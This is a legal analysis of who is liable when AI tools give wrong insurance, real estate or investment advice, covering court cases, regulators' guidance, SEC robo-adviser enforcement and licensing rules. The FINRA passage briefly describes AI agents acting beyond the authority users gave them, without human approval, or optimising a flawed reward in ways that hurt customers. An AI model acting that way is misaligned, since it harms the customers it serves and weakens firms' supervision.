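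The jury assessed Easton's damages at $197,000 and put 65% of the fault on the sellers and 5% on Valley, whose share would be $9,850. But California generally lets a victim collect all of a financial loss from any one of the parties at fault, so a broker with a small share of the blame may have to pay most of the damages if the others have no money. The appeal court ruled that the trial court had wrongly denied Valley indemnity, the right to be reimbursed by the sellers.

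The real estate industry lost under a rule it had helped to write. The National Association of Realtors' code of ethics already obliged members to discover problems that a competent investigation would reveal, and the jury was shown the code as evidence, according to the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *Easton v. Strassburger*, a retrospective written 40 years later. Even so, the decision alarmed brokers. Section 2079 of the California Civil Code now sets the duty. It requires a visual inspection of homes with one to four units, and it also applies to brokers who cooperate with the seller's broker.

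Easton and Murphy rest on different views of the customer. The California judges thought house buyers rely on a broker's expertise because they buy rarely and know little, while the New York judges thought insurance customers could mostly look after themselves. Neither view is right for every buyer. The California reasoning fits the owner of the burnt house much better than it fits Murphy, who had run a business and bought insurance for decades.

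### If the advice came from software

Suppose the agent took the $300,000 figure from an AI tool. In *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business*, the law firm Husch Blackwell imagines an agency that licenses a third-party "quoting assistant" that routinely recommends too little cover, and passes on its recommendations without checking them. The firm concludes that the licensed producer is liable.

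The man's loss is still $198,200, and he still has to show that he would have bought more cover. The agent's duty to him might even be stronger. A tool that asks about the house, calculates an amount and recommends it produces the kind of exchange that sent Voss's case to trial. The E&O Report noted in 2014 that just using a replacement-cost estimator could make a broker responsible for getting the amount right. An agency that adds a chatbot to save staff time may therefore take on duties that its staff used to avoid. The agency could reply that the client relied on the software rather than on anyone's expertise, but that argument is awkward for a business that offered the software to its clients.

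Whether the agent was careless depends on the error and how easy it was to catch. Suppose a house has 2,500 square feet and would cost $200 a square foot to rebuild, or $500,000 in total. If the tool recorded 1,500 square feet, it would calculate $300,000. Comparing the floor area with the property records would have revealed the mistake, so an agent who passed on the figure without checking would struggle to defend that.

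Insurance defence lawyers Ventura and Gittleman, in *5 Ways Insurance Agencies Can Reduce AI-Driven E&O Exposures*, advise agencies to treat AI output as a draft and check limits, exclusions and other terms against the policy documents before a client sees them. That is sensible, but it would not catch the wrong floor area, because the policy documents would show the same $300,000 the tool had recommended. The agent also has to check the information entered into the tool.

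Even a careful agent would miss some errors. The tool might have the right floor area but use building costs that its maker failed to update. If the agent chose a reputable tool and made sensible checks, a jury could find that the agent took reasonable care, and the man would lose. AI doesn't create this liability gap, because an agent who carefully used a printed cost table with the same mistake might not have been liable either.

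Avoiding AI may not always protect a professional from liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that professionals could be liable both for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. Its statement does not bind courts, but if AI tools become better than agents at estimating rebuilding costs, an agent who guesses $300,000 without one could have to explain why they didn't use it.

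### What regulators tell licensed professionals

The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate*, a March 2026 advisory, covers marketing, pricing, customer chatbots and document review. Under current law, the licensee and their broker, "not the technology provider", are responsible if an AI tool produces inaccurate information, misleading advertising or improper messages to consumers. Licensees who fail to review the output before anyone relies on it risk discipline for negligence, misrepresentation or breach of fiduciary duty, and their brokers risk discipline for poor supervision.

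The department also says that using AI for work that requires a licence "may be equivalent" to asking an unlicensed assistant to do it. A brokerage can employ unlicensed people, but they may not do that work, so a broker could be in trouble even when the AI made no mistake. The department did not say exactly how much a chatbot can tell a buyer before a licence is required.

The advisory is about licensees, and the department cannot decide who pays damages in a private lawsuit. The words "not the technology provider" would therefore protect a software company in court less than they suggest. A court could hold a licensee liable to a buyer and still order the software company to reimburse the licensee.

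The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Real Estate Licensees* (2026) takes the same position, that "the licensee, not the AI tool, will be accountable for any errors". It warns that relying too heavily on AI to discuss prices could lead to negligence claims, since automated valuations cannot assess a property's physical condition or detect recent, unrecorded renovations. Such a valuation would miss a defect like the uneven floor in Easton's guest house.

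The commission stresses that its guidelines are not rules, but they could still matter in court. The Easton court relied partly on the Realtors' code of ethics, which was not law either, when it concluded that competent brokers look for hidden problems. A buyer's lawyer could use the regulators' advice, and similar advice from insurers and defence lawyers, to show that competent professionals check AI output.

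Insurance regulators have gone further in telling companies how to manage AI, but their instructions cover a limited set of businesses. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 12 June, is addressed to all regulated entities and their agents and representatives. Decisions made with AI must meet the same legal standards as other decisions, and must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. The department expects a person to review and agree with every consequential decision before the company acts on it. Its expectations also cover outside companies that work with a regulated one, so an insurer cannot avoid them by hiring a software vendor.

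The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026), issued on 22 July, applies to insurers with certificates of authority to do business in the state. Under the bulletin, each insurer should maintain a written programme for managing AI, with senior managers in charge. The programme should include ways to notify customers that AI is in use and to vet systems bought from other companies. The bulletin does not address an independent agency that buys its own quoting tool, because the agency isn't an insurer.

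Neither department tells the provider of a general AI assistant what to do if the provider sells no insurance and works with no insurer. The Texas bulletin lists the state's licensing law, which allows only a licensed person to solicit insurance applications or collect premiums, but it does not discuss whether an AI assistant might be doing either. If the homeowner had got his $300,000 figure from such an assistant instead of an agent, he would first have to persuade a court that its provider owed him a duty.

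The bulletins also do not entitle buyers to compensation. Texas invites consumers to complain about AI and commits to investigating, which may lead to action against the company. A buyer who wants compensation still needs their own claim, for negligence or under a statute the bulletins cite.

### Why "the software did it" fails

Air Canada tried this defence and failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had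 linked to a page with the correct policy.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which resembles ordinary negligence but concerns false statements. The tribunal found all five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

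Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. The New York judges had taken a similar view of clients who don't read their policies, but Rivers was more generous and did not reduce the damages for failing to check. He awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

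The decision has attracted far more attention than a C$650 award normally would, but it does not bind courts in the United States or even other Canadian courts. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without providing a copy of them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected it. Rivers also said little about what reasonable care would have involved. He noted that the chatbot was wrong and that the airline had not explained why its other page was more trustworthy. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better, at least on whether it was careless.

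Still, the reasoning carries over easily to licensed professionals. An insurance agency has a closer relationship with its clients than an airline has with someone browsing its website, and it holds itself out as an expert. Errors-and-omissions insurers seem to expect the same result. Utica National's *AI Chatbots in Insurance Agencies*, guidance from a company that sells such cover, warns that a chatbot's answers will often count as the agency's own statements. It advises agencies to have a licensed human handle any task that would require a licence if a person did it. Because Utica National pays when agencies lose these cases, it has reason to be cautious, but also to predict them correctly.

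English lawyers explain the point in terms of vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs. An AI tool is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the employer would be liable. But an employer can be liable for an employee who used the tool carelessly, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the UK taskforce's statement. Another firm, A&O Shearman, adds that using AI may make little difference to whether a professional owes someone a duty of care.

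A professional who blames the software therefore still owes the client the same duty. Liability is harder to establish when a chatbot advised the client without any employee involved. Because no employee was careless, the client has to show that the firm itself was, perhaps by choosing a poor tool or failing to test it. A non-delegable duty, which a firm cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else, would avoid that problem. The taskforce expanded its discussion of such duties in the final version of its statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

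*Artificial Intelligence Legal, Regulatory, Guidance, and Litigation Risk Trends* (Ritchey, Letich and Navarrete, 2025), a report for the National Association of Realtors, predicts that real estate agents who use AI to write listings will probably be "strictly responsible" for the results. If that means liability without carelessness, it is stricter than the negligence law applied in Easton and Moffatt. The prediction fits licensing discipline better, at least in California, where the regulator has warned that using an AI tool "will not excuse" a misleading advertisement. Since 1 January 2026, California licensees have also had to disclose digitally altered photos in advertisements and make the originals available. A California agent who used AI to add windows to a house, as one Canadian agent did, would break that rule by not disclosing the change.

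### Recovering the money from a software vendor

An agency that pays the homeowner $198,200 may think the quoting tool's vendor should share the cost. Valley Realty could seek reimbursement from the sellers who had hidden the landslides from it. Whether an agency can recover money from its vendor depends mostly on their contract, particularly on whether it includes an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the agency for certain losses.

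Software companies often indemnify their customers against copyright claims, but the agency needs a clause that covers claims by its own clients over wrong output. Without one, the agency could argue that the tool did not perform as the contract promised, although many contracts disclaim any promise that AI output will be accurate.

Most software contracts also cap what the vendor must pay, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. If the agency pays $300 a month and the cap applies, it can recover at most $3,600, which leaves the agency or its insurer with the other $194,600. The vendor has good reason to insist on the cap, since a few claims over house fires could otherwise bankrupt it, and a small agency has little power to negotiate.

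The agency's own carelessness may also weaken its claim against the vendor. Contracts for AI tools commonly include an instruction to check the output. If the agent never compared the floor area with the property records, the homeowner can use that failure to support a claim against the agency, and the vendor can then use it to resist reimbursing the agency.

None of this delays or reduces what the agency owes the homeowner. He has no contract with the vendor and doesn't need to show whose software was wrong. But if the agency is uninsured and short of money, a good indemnity from a solvent vendor might allow it to pay him.

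Ventura and Gittleman therefore tell agencies to review their vendors' terms on indemnification, insurance and limits of liability. The Mississippi Insurance Department suggests a narrower set of terms. It asks insurers to seek audit rights and the vendor's cooperation with regulators, where appropriate and available, but does not mention indemnities. Those terms would help a regulator investigate an error but would not help anyone cover the resulting losses.

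Ventura and Gittleman also recommend keeping a record of what the client asked for, what the AI produced, what the agency checked or changed, and what cover the client bought. They suggest this to protect the agency, but the record could just as easily help the client. The dissenters in American Building Supply worried about lawsuits in which nobody could prove what the client had requested, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot and won. If the homeowner typed "I want enough to rebuild the whole house" into the agency's chatbot and it replied that $300,000 would do, he has better evidence than most people who bought insurance over the phone.

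## How robo-advisers were held to an adviser's duties

The agent who insured the New York house for $300,000 could have checked the quoting tool's figure before passing it on. A robo-adviser's clients have no one to make that check. Software decides how to invest their money and places the trades, and the firm that runs it is registered as an investment adviser. Betterment and Wealthfront made these services popular in the United States in the early 2010s, and Charles Schwab launched its own in 2015. Robo-advice therefore offers about a decade of evidence on how an adviser's duties work when a registered firm gives advice without a human adviser.

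### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client answers an online questionnaire, usually about their age, income, savings, goals and how they would react if their investments fell. The software turns the answers into a risk score and matches it to a model portfolio, a preset mix of low-cost stock and bond funds. A typical firm charges about 0.25% of the account's value a year, while many human advisers charge roughly 1%.

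The matching usually relies on modern portfolio theory, which weighs the return a client can expect against how much the value of the investments swings. In the simplest version, with one stock fund and one safe asset, the formula is:

share in stocks = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected extra return is how much more stocks are expected to earn than the safe asset, and variance is volatility squared. Suppose the firm assumes an extra return of 5% a year and a variance of 0.025 (volatility of about 16%). A client whose answers produce a risk aversion of 2.5 gets 0.05 ÷ (2.5 × 0.025), or 80% in stocks. A more cautious client with a risk aversion of 10 gets 20%. Real services use more funds and add limits, but the client's answers still determine the mix.

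Market movements then shift the account away from its target. If a client starts with $80,000 in stocks and $20,000 in the safe asset, and stocks rise 25%, stocks make up 83% of the account. Software set to allow a drift of three percentage points would sell $4,000 of stocks to get back to 80%. It does this without asking the client, and usually without an employee reviewing the trade.

Suppose a man opens an account with $100,000 that he will need in 18 months to buy a house. The questionnaire has no question about when he needs the money. Because he is young and says he is comfortable with risk, the software puts him in the portfolio with 80% in stocks. Stocks fall 30% and he loses $24,000. He would have lost $6,000 in the portfolio with 20% in stocks, so the missing question cost him $18,000. A competent human adviser would almost certainly have asked what the money was for.

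### Fitting software into a 1940 law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to firms that advise others about securities for pay. It does not require the advice to come from a human, so the SEC needed no new law for robo-advisers. The Act excludes publishers of impersonal commentary, and the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The fiduciary duty comes from the Act's antifraud section, as the Court interpreted it in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The Court also let the SEC act against an adviser without proving intent to cheat, so an adviser can violate that section by carelessly misleading clients.

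In February 2017, staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management published guidance that recognised robo-advisers as fiduciaries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers Disclosure, Suitability and Compliance Obligations*. Anderson, Burns and colleagues (2017), lawyers at another firm, told clients in *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* that robo-advisers could expect SEC staff to scrutinise their disclosure, suitability and compliance.

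The staff wanted firms to disclose that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes, and when a human might override it, for instance by halting trades in a crisis. They also said firms should not imply that they offer a full financial plan if the software ignores a client's debts and taxes. On suitability, they asked whether the questionnaire gathers enough information, whether clients can understand the questions, and whether the software catches contradictory answers. On compliance, they suggested testing the code before launch, monitoring it afterwards and overseeing any outside developer.

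The guidance closely describes what went wrong for the man with the house deposit. It does not bind anyone, but it could help him in arbitration, as the Realtors' code of ethics helped Easton.

The SEC's commissioners went further in June 2019 with a formal interpretation of the fiduciary duty, which covers both automated and human advisers. An adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. It must not put its own interests first, and it must disclose conflicts clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. A firm and its client can agree on a narrow service, such as managing one account, but the client cannot waive the duty altogether. The commissioners also doubted that a firm could ever properly use a hedge clause with retail clients. A hedge clause is a contract term that purports to free the adviser from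 liability.

A separate rule determines which regulator oversees a robo-adviser. Advisers generally need about $100 million under management to register with the SEC, and smaller ones register with the states. A small online firm with clients everywhere might have had to register in dozens of states, so in 2002 the SEC allowed firms that advise through an interactive website to register federally whatever their size. The number relying only on this exemption grew from about 107 at the end of 2015 to 261 in June 2023, according to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet*. Examiners found that nearly half of the firms they checked did not qualify. One of them, Ajenifuja Investments, kept its registration for more than three years without an interactive website.

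The SEC tightened the exemption in March 2024. A firm that uses it must now advise all its clients only through a working interactive website. The old rule let a firm advise up to 14 clients a year in other ways. Software must generate the advice from personal information that clients supply through the site. A chatbot that asks people about their finances and then recommends funds would seem to qualify.

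An adviser that used the exemption to register with the SEC would avoid most state regulation, including the $1 million insurance requirements in Oregon, Oklahoma and Vermont. A one-person AI adviser in Oregon could therefore operate without the insurance that a one-person human adviser there must carry. The exemption also discourages firms from having employees advise clients. Employees can test and review the software, but a firm could lose its federal registration if they gave clients advice over the phone.

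### Five enforcement cases

The SEC has tested these duties mostly by bringing cases. All five of the firms below settled without admitting or denying its findings.

| Firm | Year | What the SEC objected to | Payment | Did clients receive any of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | It did not do the monitoring it had promised | $250,000 | No |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | It advertised selective performance figures | $80,000 | No |
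| Schwab | 2022 | It did not disclose what holding cash cost clients | $187 million | Yes |
| Betterment | 2023 | Its code did not work as it had told clients | $9 million | Yes |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | It made false claims about AI and its services | $175,000 | No |

Wealthfront and Betterment both got into trouble over tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells a fund that has fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, then buys a similar fund. US tax law temporarily disallows the loss if the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale, a transaction known as a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales but did not, and over more than three years wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the programme.

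Betterment's failures between 2016 and 2019 were closer to ordinary software errors. It switched from scanning accounts for losses every day to every other day without telling clients. Two coding errors also stopped the software from harvesting losses for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts missed out on about $4 million of potential tax benefits.

The Schwab case concerned a conflict of interest. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees, but the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of their value in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. Its disclosures presented the cash as the result of a disciplined method for building portfolios, but its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same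 risk.

This free service could easily have cost a client more than one with a fee. If a client had $100,000 in the service, with 10% in cash, and the cash earned 0.5% in a year when the other investments earned 6%, the client would have given up $550. A competitor charging 0.25% would have cost $250. The software did what Schwab had designed it to do, and the same could be true of an AI assistant that lists a paying insurer's products first.

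Hedgeable and Global Predictions exaggerated how good they were. Hedgeable compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but counted fewer than 4% of its own accounts, which had done better than average. Global Predictions, which makes PortfolioPilot, described itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both claims false or misleading. The company also advertised tax-loss harvesting that it did not provide. Its client contract contained a hedge clause, a term purporting to limit its liability, which the SEC treated as a separate violation. A registered adviser therefore cannot simply disclaim responsibility for its software in a client contract.

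None of the five cases concerned a client whom software had put in an unsuitable portfolio. The SEC's examiners had seen signs of that problem, reporting in 2021 that some automated advisers based their advice on a few pieces of information about each client. But misleading statements are much easier to prove than bad advice, since the SEC only has to compare what a firm wrote with what its system did. The cases established that a firm must do what it tells clients it will do, and that using software is no excuse. It is less clear how good the software's advice has to be.

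### What an injured client can recover

The man who lost $18,000 of his house deposit cannot use the Advisers Act to get it back, because of *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis*. Lewis, a shareholder in a real estate investment trust, alleged that the trust's adviser had charged the trust far too much and had made it buy poor investments from an affiliated company.

The Supreme Court split five to four. The majority held that clients could sue to get out of contracts that violate the Act, because the Act declares those contracts void and Congress must have meant courts to enforce that. It refused to let clients sue for damages under the antifraud section, which only prohibits conduct and which Congress had given the SEC powers to enforce. Other securities laws of the period expressly allowed private lawsuits for damages, which suggested that Congress would have done the same here if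 it had wanted them. The dissenters would have allowed damages because Congress had passed the Act to protect clients.

The man could still cancel his contract and reclaim his fees, less the value of any service he received. He paid 0.25% a year on about $100,000 for 18 months, so he would get back at most $375, or 2% of his loss.

The main federal securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, does allow private suits, but he would have to show that the firm misled him deliberately or recklessly. Leaving out a question because nobody thought of it falls far short of that standard.

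That leaves his state-law claims, which are decent on the merits. The firm has a record of every question it asked him, and none was about when he needed the money. He would lose if the questionnaire had asked and he had ticked "more than ten years", unless his other answers should have alerted the firm to a mistake.

He probably could not take the claim to court. In 2023 the SEC's ombudsman reported that about 61% of SEC-registered advisers with retail clients required them to arbitrate disputes. Unless a brokerage is also involved, the case usually goes to a private forum instead of FINRA's. He may also struggle to find a lawyer, since a one-third contingency fee on $18,000 is only $6,000, and the lawyer gets nothing if the claim fails.

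Clients with small losses would normally sue together in a class action. But the federal Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most state-law class actions that allege misleading statements in connection with trading in nationally listed securities. These securities include the exchange-traded funds that robo-advisers mostly use. Courts disagree about how far the Act also blocks class claims for breach of fiduciary duty.

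So clients depend heavily on the regulator, and in the Betterment case this worked well. The 25,000 affected accounts lost an average of about $160 each, too little for anyone to take to arbitration. The $9 million penalty went to the affected clients and averaged $360 an account. The Wealthfront penalty went to the government instead.

The SEC is bringing fewer cases, however. It brought 784 enforcement actions in fiscal 2023, the year of the Betterment case, and 348 in fiscal 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leadership says it does not measure success by case counts. That may be right for the agency, but an SEC case is the only realistic way for a client who lost $160 to get the money back.

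### What regulators have said about newer AI

US regulators have so far applied existing duties to generative AI and written few new ones. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring advisers and brokerages to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in predictive software. This would have gone beyond the disclosure Schwab failed to make, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

In a February 2026 speech, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said that fear of liability was slowing the adoption of AI but that the challenges "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He pointed out that the industry had managed similar worries about algorithmic and quantitative models with standard disclosures and accepted compliance practices.

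Daly was more tentative about AI that interacts with investors. He acknowledged that it was still an open question whether such tools could count as marketing or investment advice, whether they might require registration, and who would be responsible for the information they generate, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). The SEC's staff had settled most of these questions for robo-advisers in 2017. A month before the speech, Daly had also said that AI models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was discussing how advisers vote their clients' shares, but robo-advisers have carried out their own recommendations from the start.

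In October the division's director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026). Later that month the SEC published its examination priorities for fiscal 2027. Examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their existing fiduciary, compliance and supervisory obligations (Randall, *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, 2026). They are reportedly also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI (InvestmentNews, *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training*, 2026). An adviser who launches a chatbot now knows that the fiduciary duty applies, but has little official guidance on how to meet it.

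FINRA treats brokerages similarly. Its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. A brokerage must have a supervisory system suited to its business, so it has to supervise any AI agent it uses. FINRA lists several ways AI agents could harm investors. They might act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, or reason in so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why they did something. A badly designed training reward could also lead an AI agent to optimise for something that hurts customers, an automated version of the Schwab problem.

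FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking what their AI agents do, restricting their actions and deciding where a human should intervene. It also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. Because these are suggestions, a brokerage can still let an AI agent trade without human approval if the firm can defend its supervision.

Some FINRA member firms are beginning to explore AI agents, including conversational ones and ones that devise trading strategies and execute the trades, according to Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert notes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. He adds that his observations create no new requirements. An AI agent that a customer brings to a brokerage raises other problems because the brokerage does not run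 it.

Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's views on advice and brokerage through AI agents, citing broker-dealers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Alois (2026) reported in *SEC And AI* that the SEC had also scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on how market participants use AI.

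### Can the same rules govern a conversation?

Robo-advisers were unusually easy to check. Ten questions with five possible answers each can produce about 9.8 million sets of answers, but these might lead to only 20 portfolios, and a computer can run through every combination in minutes. Nobody can list everything that an AI assistant might tell a client, and it can also give different answers to the same question. According to Randall, DeepVest, which sells AI to financial advisers, cites a study in which several tools' answers to identical prompts changed between sessions. DeepVest profits from doubts about its competitors, but most people who use chatbots have seen this happen.

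The 2017 guidance assumes a system more predictable than a language model. A firm can explain in a paragraph that its algorithm relies on modern portfolio theory and rebalances at a fixed threshold, but it can't similarly explain why a language model recommended one fund over another. A small change to the model or its instructions could alter thousands of answers, so the firm would have to keep repeating its tests.

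Conversations with an AI assistant also tend to change subject. The 2019 interpretation allows a robo-adviser to limit its service to one account and a dozen questions. But a client using an AI assistant may ask in the next message whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage or how much flood cover to buy, and the firm may hold no licence to advise on either.

No firm can list everything its human advisers will say. Instead, it trains them, restricts what they may recommend, keeps records and reviews a sample of their messages, and it is liable for many of the mistakes that get through. FINRA's rules already let a brokerage review individual correspondence after it is sent, though a supervisor generally has to approve a message in advance if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A chatbot's reply to one customer looks much more like correspondence than like an advertisement.

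In some respects a firm can supervise a chatbot more easily than a person, because it can store every word and test the chatbot with the same awkward question a thousand times before any client asks it. A conversation might even have saved the man his $18,000, because people mention things that no form asks about. If he had typed that he hoped to buy a house next year, a good AI assistant would have noticed. If a poor one had ignored it, he would have had written proof that the firm knew.

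A firm could also keep its investment choices predictable by using the language model to collect facts and explain results while a fixed algorithm picks the portfolio. Liberty Mutual's app in ChatGPT divides the work similarly, with the insurer's own rating engine setting the price. If the client confirmed the facts first, the recommendation would be as easy to test as a robo-adviser's. The model could still give bad reassurance, for example by telling the man that his portfolio was safe enough for a house deposit.

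An adviser's duties may be easier to extend to chatbots than to enforce. Betterment's coding errors affected clients in the same way, so the SEC could count the accounts and calculate the loss. A chatbot's bad answers would differ from client to client, and an examiner would have to read transcripts to find them. According to Randall, the SEC's examiners increasingly use AI tools, which should make that feasible if firms keep the transcripts.

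The hardest question is what counts as carelessness. Suppose a firm tests its AI assistant thoroughly and finds that it gives seriously wrong advice to one client in 1,000, a fifth as often as the firm's human advisers. With a million clients, the assistant will still mislead 1,000 people. They all have a good claim if an arbitrator asks whether a competent adviser would have given the answer they received. But they may all lose if the arbitrator asks whether the firm took reasonable care in building and testing the system, even though clients misled in the same way by a human adviser would probably win.

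The 2019 interpretation supports judging the firm by its answer rather than its testing, because it requires the advice itself to be in the client's best interest. Under ordinary negligence law, the firm has more room to use its testing as a defence. Judging the answer seems fairer to clients, who can't see the tests and chose a firm that calls itself their adviser. The firm should also be able to afford it, since the robo-adviser in this example makes a fifth as many mistakes as the human staff, and the firm is already liable for theirs.

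## Whether an unlicensed AI assistant is doing licensed work

Every firm in the robo-adviser cases had registered as an investment adviser, so it clearly owed its clients an adviser's duties. When someone asks ChatGPT which insurance policy or fund to buy, nobody holds a licence for the answer. Whether anyone needs one depends on the licensing perimeter, the legal line between activities that require a licence and those that do not. If an assistant crosses that line, a regulator can fine its provider or order it to stop, and the buyer gains some legal arguments against the provider. Legislators drew the line separately for each trade, with human practitioners in mind.

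### Insurance: "sell, solicit or negotiate"

Every US state requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* sets out Arizona's definitions, which are close to those in most other states:

- To sell is to exchange an insurance contract for money or its equivalent on behalf of an insurer.
- To solicit is to attempt to sell insurance, or to ask or urge someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company.
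- To negotiate is to advise a buyer directly about the benefits, terms or conditions of a particular contract. It counts only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it from insurers for buyers.

The firm's lawyers tested a popular chatbot against these definitions. They told it they lived in Austin, Texas, worked from home and drove a 2021 BMW X3, generally within ten miles of home, and asked what car insurance to get. The chatbot gave average prices, suggested full coverage, listed some insurers to get quotes from and recommended a comparison tool. The lawyers thought the answer was much like a Forbes article.

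Then they told the chatbot to act as their personal insurance agent, said they planned to rely on its guidance, and asked which cover to apply for and from which company. The chatbot readily took the role. It named one insurer's policy, gave cover levels and deductibles, estimated a premium of $75 to $110 a month and explained why the policy suited someone who drove so little. It also offered to help fill in the insurer's quote form.

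The lawyers call the experiment unscientific, and they clearly wrote the second prompt with the definitions in mind, since it asks for the policy's "substantive benefits". Few buyers talk like that, but one who types "just tell me which one to get" is asking for the same thing.

It is unclear whether the second answer needed a licence. The chatbot did not sell anything. It advised on the benefits of a particular policy, but this was not negotiating under Arizona's wording, because its provider neither sold insurance nor obtained it for buyers. The chatbot came closest to soliciting, because it told the user to get a quote for a particular policy from a particular company. The provider could reply that suggesting a quote is not urging someone to apply, and that a company with nothing to gain from the sale is not soliciting. But the definition does not mention a commission, so the provider's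 lack of one may not protect it. Husch Blackwell leaves the question open and notes that regulators have yet to show how they will treat chatbots that act as insurance agents.

Payments from insurers would strengthen the case for requiring a licence. Many states let an unlicensed person collect a fixed fee for referring a customer if they do not discuss the terms of any policy. Coverager's *InsurConnect comes to ChatGPT* describes an app that appears not to need a licence. It helps Texans find a licensed insurance agent and passes on their details if they consent. Agencies can pay for better placement and for referrals, but InsurConnect says it does not quote or sell insurance or act as an agency. A general assistant that took similar payments and also recommended policies would have a much weaker argument that it needs no licence.

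Some states also require a licence for advice alone. New York, for example, requires one to take a fee for evaluating insurance policies or making recommendations about them. A chatbot's subscription price might count as such a fee, although it covers many other things too.

None of this is much help to the woman by the river, who asked whether a standard homeowner's policy covers floods and got the wrong answer. The answer didn't concern a particular insurer or contract, so giving it probably required no licence in any state. Whether insurance advice requires a licence depends on how specific it is, but a false general statement can cost a buyer as much as a bad recommendation.

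### Investments: advice for compensation

The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, according to National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025). It also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for compensation. This test doesn't require selling anything, so a chatbot can meet it more easily than the insurance test.

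Since a 1987 release, the SEC's staff have interpreted "compensation" to include any economic benefit, whether from the client or someone else, even if the adviser doesn't charge separately for advice. A $20 monthly subscription could therefore count. The staff also consider a person to be in the business of advising if they give specific investment advice on more than rare occasions, as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users does.

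A provider's best defence is the publisher's exclusion, under which the Act exempts the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The publication must offer disinterested commentary and not promotion, must not tailor its advice to any subscriber's needs, and must come out regularly rather than in response to market events.

The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that commented on the markets and recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him.

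The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without dissent. The majority found that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice to clients, not impersonal publishing. Lowe's subscribers all got the same newsletter, so the exclusion covered him as long as his dealings with them did not become personal. Three justices thought that the Act did cover Lowe but that the First Amendment protected him. They also drew the line at personal advice, reasoning that the state can license someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment based on that client's circumstances.

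Courts have since applied the distinction to the internet. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a stock picker known online as Tokyo Joe, who charged members for a website, emails and a chat room, argued that he was a publisher. A federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the case because the SEC had alleged that he answered members individually and secretly traded in the shares he recommended.

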